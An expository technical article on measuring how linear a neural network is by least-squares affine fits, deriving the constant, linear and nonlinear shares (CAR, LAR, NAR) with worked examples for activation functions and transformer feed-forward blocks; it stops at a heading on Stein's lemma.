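# Splitting a neural network's function into constant, linear and nonlinear parts by least squares

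## Networks as functions, and fitting a line to them

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying by matrices and adding fixed vectors. Between these steps, the network applies simple nonlinear functions. Without them, a network of any depth could do no more than one matrix and one added vector can do. One way to find out how much nonlinearity a particular trained network uses is to fit the best straight-line approximation to it by least squares, the method statisticians use to draw a line through scattered points, and then measure how far the network's outputs are from that approximation.

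The fit splits the network's function into a constant part, a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. George Philipp's thesis, *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), named the relative sizes of these parts CAR, LAR and NAR. Later researchers applied the same fit to pieces of trained language models and found that some were almost perfectly linear and others were far from linear.

### Functions and input distributions

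The function $f$ takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns a vector $f(x)$. It can stand for a whole network, one layer, or a single activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to each of its intermediate numbers. The best-known activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$. GELU, common in language models, is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

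The researcher chooses which part of the network to treat as $f$, and that choice affects how linear $f$ appears. Many networks add a block's input $x$ to its output $g(x)$, giving $x+g(x)$. Because $x$ is linear, the sum will look nearly linear if $g(x)$ is small compared with $x$, even when $g$ itself is highly nonlinear. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) makes this point about language models.

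How good an approximation is also depends on the inputs it is tested on. The input distribution is the probability distribution over inputs used to compute all averages, so it determines how much each input counts. It can come from data, such as the images in a dataset or the internal vectors that a language model produces while it processes Wikipedia articles, or it can be a mathematical idealisation. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, it requires the fewest further assumptions.

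Three averages do most of the work, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over the input distribution. The mean $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ is the typical output. The covariance matrix

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x]=\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mathbb{E}[x])(x-\mathbb{E}[x])^T\big]$$

has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, how each pair of coordinates varies together; $\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),x]$ does the same for outputs paired with inputs. The average squared size of the function is $\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2$, the squared length of the output vector, averaged. It equals the squared length of the mean output plus the total variance of the outputs:

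$$\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x)],$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal.

### Fitting the line

Strictly, a linear map is multiplication by a matrix, $x\mapsto Ax$, and it sends zero to zero. An affine map adds a fixed vector, $x\mapsto Ax+b$. In one dimension, $3x$ is linear and $3x+2$ is affine. Much of the literature ignores the difference. For example, *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* uses "least squares linear fit" for a fit with an added vector. This is mostly harmless, since attaching a constant 1 to every input turns an affine map into a linear one. Here, though, the constant and linear parts have separate shares, so the word "affine" is useful.

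The least-squares fit is the affine map with the smallest average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|f(x)-(Ax+b)\|^2$. For example, suppose $f$ is ReLU and the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The outputs are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the mean input is 0 and the mean output is 0.6. The variance of the input is $(4+1+0+1+4)/5=2$, and the covariance of input and output is $(0+0+0+1+4)/5=1$. The slope of the best line is the covariance divided by the variance, which is 0.5. The line passes through the point of means, $(0, 0.6)$, so it is $0.5x+0.6$.

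| $x$ | ReLU$(x)$ | Fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The fitted line's average squared error is 0.14, compared with 0.30 for the line joining the two end points. The fitted slope of 0.5 is not the slope of ReLU at any of the five points, since ReLU is flat left of zero, has slope 1 right of zero and has a corner at zero. A least-squares line minimizes the average squared error over the whole distribution, unlike a tangent, which describes the function close to one input.

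With vectors in place of single numbers the recipe is the same, and division by the variance becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix:

$$A=\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),x]\,\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1},\qquad b=\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-A\,\mathbb{E}[x].$$

This requires finite variances and an invertible input covariance, meaning that no input coordinate is an exact affine combination of the others.

If the five inputs shift one step to the right, to −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best line for ReLU becomes $0.8x+0.4$ and the average squared miss falls to 0.08. If they shift far enough that every input is positive, the miss is zero. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule that the fitted coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs exactly when the underlying function is nonlinear. It adds that almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range of inputs. A statement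 that a network is "90 percent linear" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input distribution. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also cautions that even the best linear approximation to a curved function can be a bad one.

### What is left over is not noise

In ordinary statistics, a line can miss a data point for two reasons. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates them with a single input variable, a curve showing the true average response, and the best straight line through that curve. The gap between a data point and the line is the gap between the curve and the line, which the paper calls "the nonlinearity", plus the gap between the point and the curve, which is noise. Noise arises, for example, when two patients with identical measurements respond differently to the same drug, so no function of the measurements can predict both responses.

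When the target is a network's own output, the second gap disappears, because the same input always gives the same output (unless a deliberately random component, which some training methods require, is left on). Whatever the best affine map misses is therefore nonlinearity. The fit uses no labels, so it works the same way whether or not the network is good at its task.

This depends on giving $f$ its whole input. If we fit the full output using only part of the input, the missing part will make the output vary in ways the fit cannot capture, and that variation will be mistaken for nonlinearity even if the network is linear.

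The fitted line has sampling error even without noise, because in practice researchers estimate the averages from a finite number of inputs. Buja and colleagues show this with two samples of five points each, all lying exactly on the same curve, that produce two different lines. If the curve were straight, both samples would produce the same line.

### Scoring the fit

The usual score is $R^2$, the part of the output variance that the affine fit explains:

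$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)-(Ax+b)\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x)]}.$$

The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so $\mathrm{FVU}=1-R^2$. In the five-point example, the variance of the output is 0.64, so the FVU is $0.14/0.64\approx0.22$ and $R^2$ is 0.78. After the one-step shift, $R^2$ is 0.94. Because variance measures spread around the mean, $R^2$ does not depend on the mean output. Adding 1,000 to every output would leave $R^2$ unchanged, even though the constant part would then be much larger than the linear and nonlinear parts.

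For a function with many outputs, the formula pools them, and outputs with large variance dominate the total. If the fit perfectly captures one output with variance 100 and captures none of another with variance 1, the pooled $R^2$ is 0.99, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.5. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) therefore reports both the pooled score and the median over individual outputs.

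Scoring a fit accurately also requires held-out data, meaning inputs not used in the fitting. Two points always lie on a line, so an affine fit to ReLU at two inputs has no error on those two, however large its error is elsewhere. With 768 input coordinates, an affine map can usually pass exactly through 769 sampled points of any function. This overfitting shows up on held-out inputs, where a bad enough fit can even score below zero, which means it predicts worse than the constant mean output would.

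### Inside a transformer layer

Most of the recent measurements concern transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes every token's vector separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. In the common arrangement, with $x$ for the residual stream as it enters the layer,

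$$h=x+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),\qquad x_{\text{next}}=h+\mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(h)),$$

where LN is layer normalisation, a step that brings each vector to a standard scale. Some models, including the Pythia family that appears in several of the studies, compute attention and feed-forward output in parallel instead.

The feed-forward block is the natural target for an affine fit, since its output for a token depends on that token's input vector and on nothing else. Attention output also depends on the other tokens, so a fit from one token's vector alone would run into the missing-input problem. In its classic form the feed-forward block is

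$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector of width $d$ to a hidden layer, usually of width $4d$. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each hidden number separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to width $d$. Delete $\sigma$ and the block becomes

$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)x+(W_2b_1+b_2),$$

a single affine map. The wide hidden layer then does nothing that a $d\times d$ matrix could not. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, $d$ is 768 and each feed-forward block has 4,722,432 parameters; one affine map of the same width has 590,592. All the nonlinearity of the block comes from $\sigma$.

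The collapsed map generally differs from the least-squares fit. Deleting $\sigma$ changes the function, while the fit approximates the original function, including $\sigma$, over the inputs the network actually receives.

Many newer models use a gated block, which passes one of two hidden vectors through an activation function and then multiplies the two entry by entry. With the activation function removed, the block computes a quadratic function, a sum of products of pairs of inputs, rather than a linear one. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies this version.

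$R^2$ compares a block's output with the output of its affine fit. It does not reveal whether the difference matters to the model's predictions. For that, researchers put the fitted map in the block's place, run the model on text and record its perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it:

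$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1t\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a token and $t$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives probability 1/4 to each correct next token has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Lower perplexity is better. Papers report changes in perplexity differently. Balogh would report a rise from 20 to 21 as 5 percent, and Whipp would report it as one point.

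### Why a matrix is easier to read

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, and matrices are among the easiest parts of it to analyze. The singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a list of input directions, each paired with an output direction and a gain. Inputs along a direction with zero gain have no effect on the output. Because the effect of a sum of inputs is the sum of their effects, the list describes how the matrix acts on every possible input. Multiplying the matrices of two consecutive linear steps gives a single matrix that does both.

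Elhage and colleagues relied heavily on that last property. They multiplied out the weights of small transformers to trace paths from input tokens to predictions. They could do this because they left out the feed-forward blocks, which contain a GELU, and one cannot multiply matrices through an activation function. They called the omission a major weakness, since these blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

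Even ReLU shows this difficulty. It outputs 0 for an input of −1 and 2 for an input of 2, but for the sum of those inputs, 1, it outputs 1 rather than 2. In general, we can't work out a nonlinear function's response to a combination of inputs from its responses to each one, and a block with thousands of hidden units has too many combinations to list. Some nonlinear functions can still be analyzed algebraically. Pearce and colleagues can decompose their quadratic blocks with eigenvectors, but they have to train models with that special design. An affine fit works on an existing network without changing it, but is only an approximation. Belrose and Rigg propose interpreting the fitted coefficients when $R^2$ is high. A matrix from a fit with a low $R^2$ is just as easy to decompose, but it leaves most of the variation in the block's output unexplained.

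## How the fit splits a function into three parts that sum to one

A few lines of algebra prove both the formulas for the fitted matrix $A$ and vector $b$ and the split into constant, linear and nonlinear parts.

### Deriving the fit

Write $m=\mathbb{E}[x]$ for the mean input, $\bar f=\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ for the mean output, $\Sigma=\mathrm{Cov}[x]$ for the input covariance and $C=\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),x]$ for the covariance of outputs with inputs. Any affine map $Ax+b$ is also $A(x-m)+c$ with $c=b+Am$, so choosing $A$ and $b$ amounts to choosing $A$ and $c$. The average squared error then breaks in two:

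$$\mathbb{E}\|f(x)-A(x-m)-c\|^2=\|\bar f-c\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|(f(x)-\bar f)-A(x-m)\|^2.$$

The cross term is zero because $f(x)-\bar f$ and $x-m$ both average to zero. Only the first term contains $c$, and it is zero at $c=\bar f$. So the best affine map passes through $(m,\bar f)$ whatever its slope, which gives $b=\bar f-Am$.

The second term decides the slope. Multiplied out, it is $\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x)]-2\,\mathrm{Tr}(AC^T)+\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma A^T)$, a quadratic in $A$. Completing the square, as one would for an ordinary parabola, turns it into

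$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x)]-\mathrm{Tr}(C\Sigma^{-1}C^T)+\mathrm{Tr}\big((A-C\Sigma^{-1})\,\Sigma\,(A-C\Sigma^{-1})^T\big).$$

The last trace is never negative, and when $\Sigma$ is invertible it is zero only at $A=C\Sigma^{-1}$, so this is the only best map. The other two terms are the remaining error, so the fit accounts for $\mathrm{Tr}(C\Sigma^{-1}C^T)$ of the output variance.

Each row of $A$ depends on only one output coordinate, so fitting all the outputs together gives the same map as fitting them one at a time. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* gives the formula transposed, as $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}[x,f(x)]$, because Philipp writes inputs as rows and puts the matrix on the right.

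### The three components

With the best $A$ in hand, the function is a sum of three pieces:

$$f(x)=\underbrace{\bar f}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{A(x-m)}_{\text{linear}}+\underbrace{\tilde f(x)}_{\text{nonlinear}},\qquad \tilde f(x)=f(x)-Ax-b.$$

These are the constant, linear and nonlinear components as Philipp defines them. He divides the average squared size of each by that of the whole function and calls the results the constant, linear and nonlinear approximation ratios:

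$$\mathrm{CAR}=\frac{\|\bar f\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2},\qquad \mathrm{LAR}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|A(x-m)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2},\qquad \mathrm{NAR}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\tilde f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2}.$$

The only requirement is that $f$ is not zero everywhere on the distribution. The numerator of LAR is the quantity $\mathrm{Tr}(C\Sigma^{-1}C^T)$ from the derivation.

The constant component is the mean output $\bar f$, not the intercept $b$. The intercept is the value of the fitted map at $x=0$, which may lie far from any input the network receives. For $f(x)=x^2$ with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $x-\tfrac16$, so the intercept is $-\tfrac16$ while the mean output is $\tfrac13$. Splitting the function into $-\tfrac16$, $x$ and a remainder would give shares that add up to 1.83, because the first two pieces partly cancel. Centring the linear piece removes this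 cancellation.

$R^2$ leaves out the constant component, so the linear and nonlinear shares include the factor $1-\mathrm{CAR}$ to account for it: $\mathrm{LAR}=(1-\mathrm{CAR})\,R^2$ and $\mathrm{NAR}=(1-\mathrm{CAR})(1-R^2)$. A large constant component therefore makes both of these shares small.

### Why the shares sum to one

Two functions $g$ and $h$ are orthogonal with respect to an input distribution when $\mathbb{E}[g(x)^Th(x)]=0$. This expectation acts like the dot product of two vectors, so Pythagoras' theorem applies, and the mean squared size of a sum of orthogonal functions is the sum of their mean squared sizes. To use this for the constant, linear and nonlinear parts, we need to check that all three pairs are orthogonal.

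The constant and linear components are orthogonal because $x-m$ averages to zero, so $\bar f^TA\,\mathbb{E}[x-m]=0$. The constant and nonlinear components are orthogonal because the remainder also averages to zero: $\mathbb{E}[\tilde f(x)]=\bar f-\bar f-A\,\mathbb{E}[x-m]=0$. For the linear and nonlinear components, start with the covariance between the remainder and the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde f(x)(x-m)^T]=C-A\Sigma=C-C\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma=0.$$

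Every coordinate of the remainder is thus uncorrelated with every coordinate of the input, so the remainder is orthogonal to $A(x-m)$. Philipp proves the stronger result that the remainder is orthogonal to every affine map with the same number of outputs.

Expanding $\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2$ now gives three squared sizes plus twice three cross terms. The cross terms are all zero. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2$ gives

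$$\mathrm{CAR}+\mathrm{LAR}+\mathrm{NAR}=1.$$

Fitting a second affine map to the remainder gives the zero map, because the new matrix is $\mathrm{Cov}[\tilde f(x),x]\,\Sigma^{-1}=0$ and the new intercept is $\mathbb{E}[\tilde f(x)]=0$. The first fit therefore extracts everything an affine map can.

The three parts are orthogonal on average over the input distribution, but they can cancel at a single input. For a standard normal input (Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1), ReLU has a constant part of 0.399 and a linear part of $0.5x$, as worked out below. At $x=-2$, the constant, linear and nonlinear parts are 0.399, −1 and 0.601, which sum to ReLU's output of zero.

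The remainder is uncorrelated with the inputs but not independent of them. *Assumption Lean Regression* makes this point about regression in general, and adds that orthogonality follows from the definition of least squares rather than from an assumption about the data. In a deterministic network, $x$ determines $\tilde f(x)$ exactly. A different kind of model, such as a quadratic one, may predict the remainder very well.

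Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) point out in *Models as Approximations I* that the true remainder is orthogonal to the inputs over the whole distribution, but generally not within a finite sample. Shares computed on held-out inputs therefore sum to one only approximately.

### When the input covariance is singular

The derivation used $\Sigma^{-1}$, which does not exist if some direction in input space has no variance. Philipp assumes that it exists and shows that it does whenever the distribution has a continuous, positive density on some open region. He recommends a projection or a change of coordinates when the inverse does not exist.

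Singular covariances occur in transformers. GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates from every coordinate, so the coordinates sum to zero and any one of them can be computed from the others. The covariance remains singular after the learned scale and shift that follow.

The matrix is then no longer unique, but the split still is. Suppose an input has two coordinates that are always equal. The maps $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1-4x_2$ have different coefficients but give the same output on every input that can occur, so the fitted values, components and shares are the same whichever map is used. Software usually replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ by the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma$ along the directions that have variance and ignores the rest. Here it would give $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, the map with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. All the orthogonality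 results above still hold, but anyone interpreting the entries of $A$ should first check that the data determine them.

Only exact affine relations between the inputs make $\Sigma$ singular. Buja and colleagues allow inputs that are nonlinear functions of one another. Layer normalisation gives every vector nearly the same length before the learned scale is applied, but that constraint is nonlinear and does not by itself make $\Sigma$ singular.

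### Activation functions under a standard normal input

Philipp considered the three shares hard to compute for practical networks on practical data, so he computed them only for activation functions with a standard normal input. Here $m=0$ and $\Sigma=1$, and the fit needs only two averages, $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ for the constant component and $\mathbb{E}[xf(x)]$ for the slope.

For ReLU, the mean output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. The slope is the average of $x^2$ counted only where $x$ is positive, which by symmetry is half of $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, so 0.5. The average squared size is the same half, 0.5. Therefore

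$$\mathrm{CAR}=\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2}=\frac1\pi\approx0.318,\qquad \mathrm{LAR}=\frac{1/4}{1/2}=0.5,\qquad \mathrm{NAR}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\approx0.182.$$

The table gives the results for ReLU and five other functions. GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The sigmoid is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

| Function | Mean | Slope | Average square | CAR | LAR | NAR | $R^2$ |
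|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.733 |
| GELU | 0.282 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.187 | 0.588 | 0.225 | 0.723 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.293 | 0.852 | 0.146 | 0.002 | 0.984 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.798 | 0 | 1 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.363 | 0 |
| $x^3$ | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

Most of the zeros come from symmetry. Every function is the sum of an even part, which takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$, and an odd part, which changes sign. When the input distribution is symmetric about zero, the slope depends only on the odd part and the mean only on the even part. The square and the absolute value are even, so they have no linear component. ReLU and GELU both have an odd part of exactly $x/2$, so their linear components are identical and the rest of each function is its even part.

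GELU has a larger nonlinear share than ReLU and a slightly lower $R^2$, even though GELU is smooth and ReLU has a corner, so a smoother function is not necessarily closer to linear. The best line can also differ from the tangent at zero. For $x^3$, the tangent there is flat, but the best line has slope 3 and explains 60 percent of the variance.

The sigmoid row shows how much the choice of score can matter. The sigmoid's nonlinear share is 0.002, while its fraction of variance unexplained is about 0.016, about seven times as large. The difference comes from the constant 0.5, which makes up most of the function's size. Both scores are small, which supports Philipp's remark that the sigmoid is very close to linear in the least-squares sense.

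### Functions with the same remainder

The remainder of ReLU is exactly half that of $|x|$ for every input distribution, although the two functions look quite different in the table. This is because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|$, the remainder of a sum is the sum of the remainders, and $x$ has no remainder. With a standard normal input, the remainder is $\tfrac12\big(|x|-\sqrt{2/\pi}\big)$ for ReLU and $|x|-\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for $|x|$.

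To compare shapes without regard to size, *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* introduces a normalised remainder, the "nonlinear basis". The printed definition is $\tilde f$ divided by $\mathbb{E}\|\tilde f\|^2$, and Philipp states that ReLU and the absolute value share the same one. Under the printed formula they do not. Halving the remainder divides the denominator by four, so ReLU would get a basis twice as large as that of the absolute value. The formula is missing a square root. With

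$$\frac{\tilde f(x)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\tilde f(x)\|^2}}$$

the two agree, and the result has an average squared size of one, as a basis function normally should. The slip does not affect the definitions of CAR, LAR and NAR.

### When the remainder behaves like noise

Theorists who study simplified networks had been using this split of an activation function before Philipp named the shares. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, describe an activation function $\sigma$ with a standard normal input $z$ by three numbers:

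$$\mu_0=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)],\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb{E}[z\sigma(z)],\qquad \mu_2=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2}.$$

These are the mean, the slope and the root-mean-square size of the remainder. For ReLU they are 0.399, 0.5 and 0.301.

Hu and Lu consider a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. They compare it with a surrogate that has no activation function and instead multiplies each hidden unit's input by $\mu_1$, adds $\mu_0$, and adds fresh Gaussian noise of size $\mu_2$ in place of the remainder. They prove that the two models have the same training and test errors in the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples grow in fixed proportion. In their simulations, with 200 inputs and 600 training examples, the errors were already very close.

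The reason is that the covariance of the real hidden units approaches that of the surrogate's hidden units, $\mu_1^2F^TF+\mu_2^2I$, where $F$ holds the random weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated, like separate sources of noise. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) uses the same split of $\sigma$ and proves a similar equivalence for models trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs.

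Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, put the nonlinearity in the function to be learned instead. Their learner can represent only linear functions, and it sees labels that come from a nonlinear function plus random label noise. The ratio of nonlinear to linear variance in that function is NAR/LAR in the terms used here. When there are fewer input features than training examples or hidden features, the expected test error is

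$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{nl}}^2}{1-N_f/M},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $\sigma_{\mathrm{nl}}^2$ that of the nonlinear part, $N_f$ the number of input features and $M$ the number of training examples. Only the sum of the two variances matters. With twice as many examples as features, the test error is twice that sum, and nothing in the formula distinguishes a curved target from a noisy one.

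Although a network's remainder is not noise, it acts like noise in these models because the learner cannot represent it or because the weights that mix it are random. Hu and Lu assume Gaussian inputs and random first-layer weights. Their proof also assumes an odd activation function, which rules out ReLU, although they expect the result to extend to it. In a real network, training shapes the first-layer weights, so the hidden units' remainders can align and carry information that later layers use.

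### Changes that alter the shares

Cosmetic changes to a function would not affect a good measure of linearity, but some of them do affect the shares. The table starts from ReLU with a standard normal input, then moves to a function with two outputs, $x$ and $|x|$. Figures are rounded.

| Function | CAR | LAR | NAR | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.733 |
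| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.733 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1$ | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.040 | 0.733 |
| $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0.064 | 0.900 | 0.036 | 0.961 |
| $(x,\ \lvert x\rvert)$ | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.733 |
| $(x,\ 10\lvert x\rvert)$ | 0.630 | 0.010 | 0.360 | 0.027 |
| $(10x,\ \lvert x\rvert)$ | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

Multiplying the whole function by a nonzero number multiplies each component by the same number, so the three fractions stay the same. Rotating the output vector doesn't change them either, because rotation preserves length.

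Adding a constant to the function changes its constant component but not its linear or nonlinear components. Because the constant component is part of the denominator of all three shares, every share changes, while $R^2$ does not. A block with a large output bias can therefore have a tiny nonlinear share even when an affine map explains little of the variation in its output. Subtracting the mean from ReLU instead lowers CAR to zero and raises LAR to 0.733, which equals $R^2$.

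Adding a linear function also changes $R^2$. The remainder of $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is the same as that of ReLU, but it is a smaller share of the total because the function is much larger. This is why Balogh warns about blocks that add their input to their output.

Rescaling the outputs by different factors changes the shares the most. The fit treats each output separately, so multiplying $|x|$ by ten just multiplies one row of the fitted map by ten. But large outputs dominate both the shares and the pooled $R^2$. In the last two rows of the table, $R^2$ goes from 0.027 to 0.996, although the functions differ only in their units. When outputs have no natural common scale, a single pooled share depends more on the choice of units than on the function.

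The shares do not depend on the choice of input coordinates, such as whether temperatures are recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Let $x=Mu+v$ with $M$ invertible, and treat the network as a function of $u$. An affine function of $x$ is an affine function of $u$ and vice versa, so the best fit gives the same output for each underlying input and the three components are the same. Only the matrix changes, from $A$ to $AM$.

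This holds only if the network's first step changes to match the new coordinates. Rescaling the inputs without changing the function changes the input distribution, which generally alters the shares. GELU's linear share is 0.588 when its input has standard deviation 1 and about 0.98 when the standard deviation is 0.1, because the curve is almost straight near zero. ReLU is an exception for inputs centred on zero, since shrinking its input by a factor shrinks its output by the same factor.

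### Why the shares depend on where the inputs fall

The function $x^2$ makes the dependence on the distribution easy to calculate. For inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, the mean output is $\tfrac13$, the average squared output is $\tfrac15$ and the slope is zero by symmetry. The shares are

$$\mathrm{CAR}=\frac{1/9}{1/5}=\frac59,\qquad\mathrm{LAR}=0,\qquad\mathrm{NAR}=\frac49.$$

On the right half alone, $[0,1]$, the mean and the average square of $x^2$ are the same as before, so CAR is still $\tfrac59\approx0.556$. But the covariance of $x^2$ with $x$ is now $\tfrac14-\tfrac16=\tfrac1{12}$, which equals the variance of $x$, so the slope is 1. The linear share is $\tfrac1{12}\div\tfrac15=\tfrac5{12}\approx0.417$. The nonlinear share falls to $\tfrac1{36}\approx0.028$, and $R^2$ rises from 0 to 0.94.

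The left half, $[-1,0]$, gives the same shares with a slope of −1. So an affine map explains 94 percent of the variance on either half but none on both together. A high $R^2$ on each of two sets of inputs does not guarantee a high $R^2$ on their union, because the two fits may be different maps.

The same thing happens without any sharp boundary. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the best line for $x^2$ has slope $2a$, and

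$$R^2=\frac{2a^2}{2a^2+s^2}.$$

This is zero when the inputs are centred at zero and 0.95 when their mean is three standard deviations from zero. Buja and colleagues likewise use $x^2$ to show that inputs symmetric about zero give no overall direction of association, while inputs far from zero compared with their spread give an excellent linear fit.

They also rewrite the slope in a way that makes the cause visible. Draw two inputs $x$ and $x'$ independently and take the slope of the line joining their two points on the curve. For a single input variable, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of these pairwise slopes:

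$$A=\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{x-x'}\right],\qquad w=\frac{(x-x')^2}{\mathbb{E}[(x-x')^2]}.$$

The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of inputs, with the most weight on pairs that lie far apart. For $f(x)=x^2$, the slope between $x$ and $x'$ is $x+x'$, so the fitted slope depends on the inputs. For a straight line, all the pairwise slopes are equal, so reweighting them doesn't change their average.

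With several input variables, Buja and colleagues first regress each input on all the others and keep the residual. They then apply the formula with pairwise slopes calculated from that residual. A coefficient in $A$ therefore depends on which other inputs are in the fit and on how the inputs vary together. It gives the change in the fitted map's output when one input rises by one unit and the rest stay fixed, but this is not, in general, the change in the network's output.

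As the first section stated, the coefficients depend on the input distribution exactly when the function is nonlinear. If $f$ is affine, the fit returns $f$ whatever the distribution. If $f$ is not affine, consider a distribution on $d+1$ inputs in general position, which in one dimension means any two distinct points. An affine map can match $f$ at all of these inputs, so the fit does. Since $f$ is not affine, it differs from this fit at some other input. If that input replaces one of the $d+1$, chosen so that the points stay in general position, the new fit matches $f$ where the old one did not, so the coefficients change.

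*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity as well-specified when it does not depend on where the inputs fall. Otherwise, its value is a compromise between the values that would fit different regions of the input space. By this definition, an affine fit to any non-affine network is misspecified.

Ignoring the input distribution can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Assumption Lean Regression* describes an imaginary study of income and education in which the same curve relates the two for men and women. If the two sexes have different ranges of education, straight-line fits give them different slopes, and an analyst may conclude that employers reward education differently by sex, when the real difference is in how much education each sex has. Similarly, if a researcher fits the same feed-forward block on two kinds of text and gets two different matrices,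 the matrices differ because the two sets of inputs cover different regions of one fixed nonlinear function.

Buja and colleagues defend such fits against statisticians who doubt they deserve attention. They quote David Freedman, who questioned in 2006 why anyone should care about the variance of "an estimator for the wrong parameter". They answer that flawed models are unavoidable, that people sometimes accept a flaw for simplicity, and that it matters more for a best approximation to have a useful interpretation than to be true. The objection is weaker for networks than for incomes, because an economist sees only scattered data and may mistake the line for the true relationship, whereas a researcher with a network can evaluate $f$ at any input and measure how far the line is from it.

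## Exact formulas when the inputs are Gaussian

The formula $A=C\Sigma^{-1}$ holds for every input distribution, but using it requires $C$, the covariance between the network's outputs and its inputs. For most distributions, the only practical way to find $C$ is to run the network on many sampled inputs. When the inputs are Gaussian, however, the best slope equals the function's average derivative, which we can calculate for a network with one hidden layer from the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs.

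### Stein's lemma

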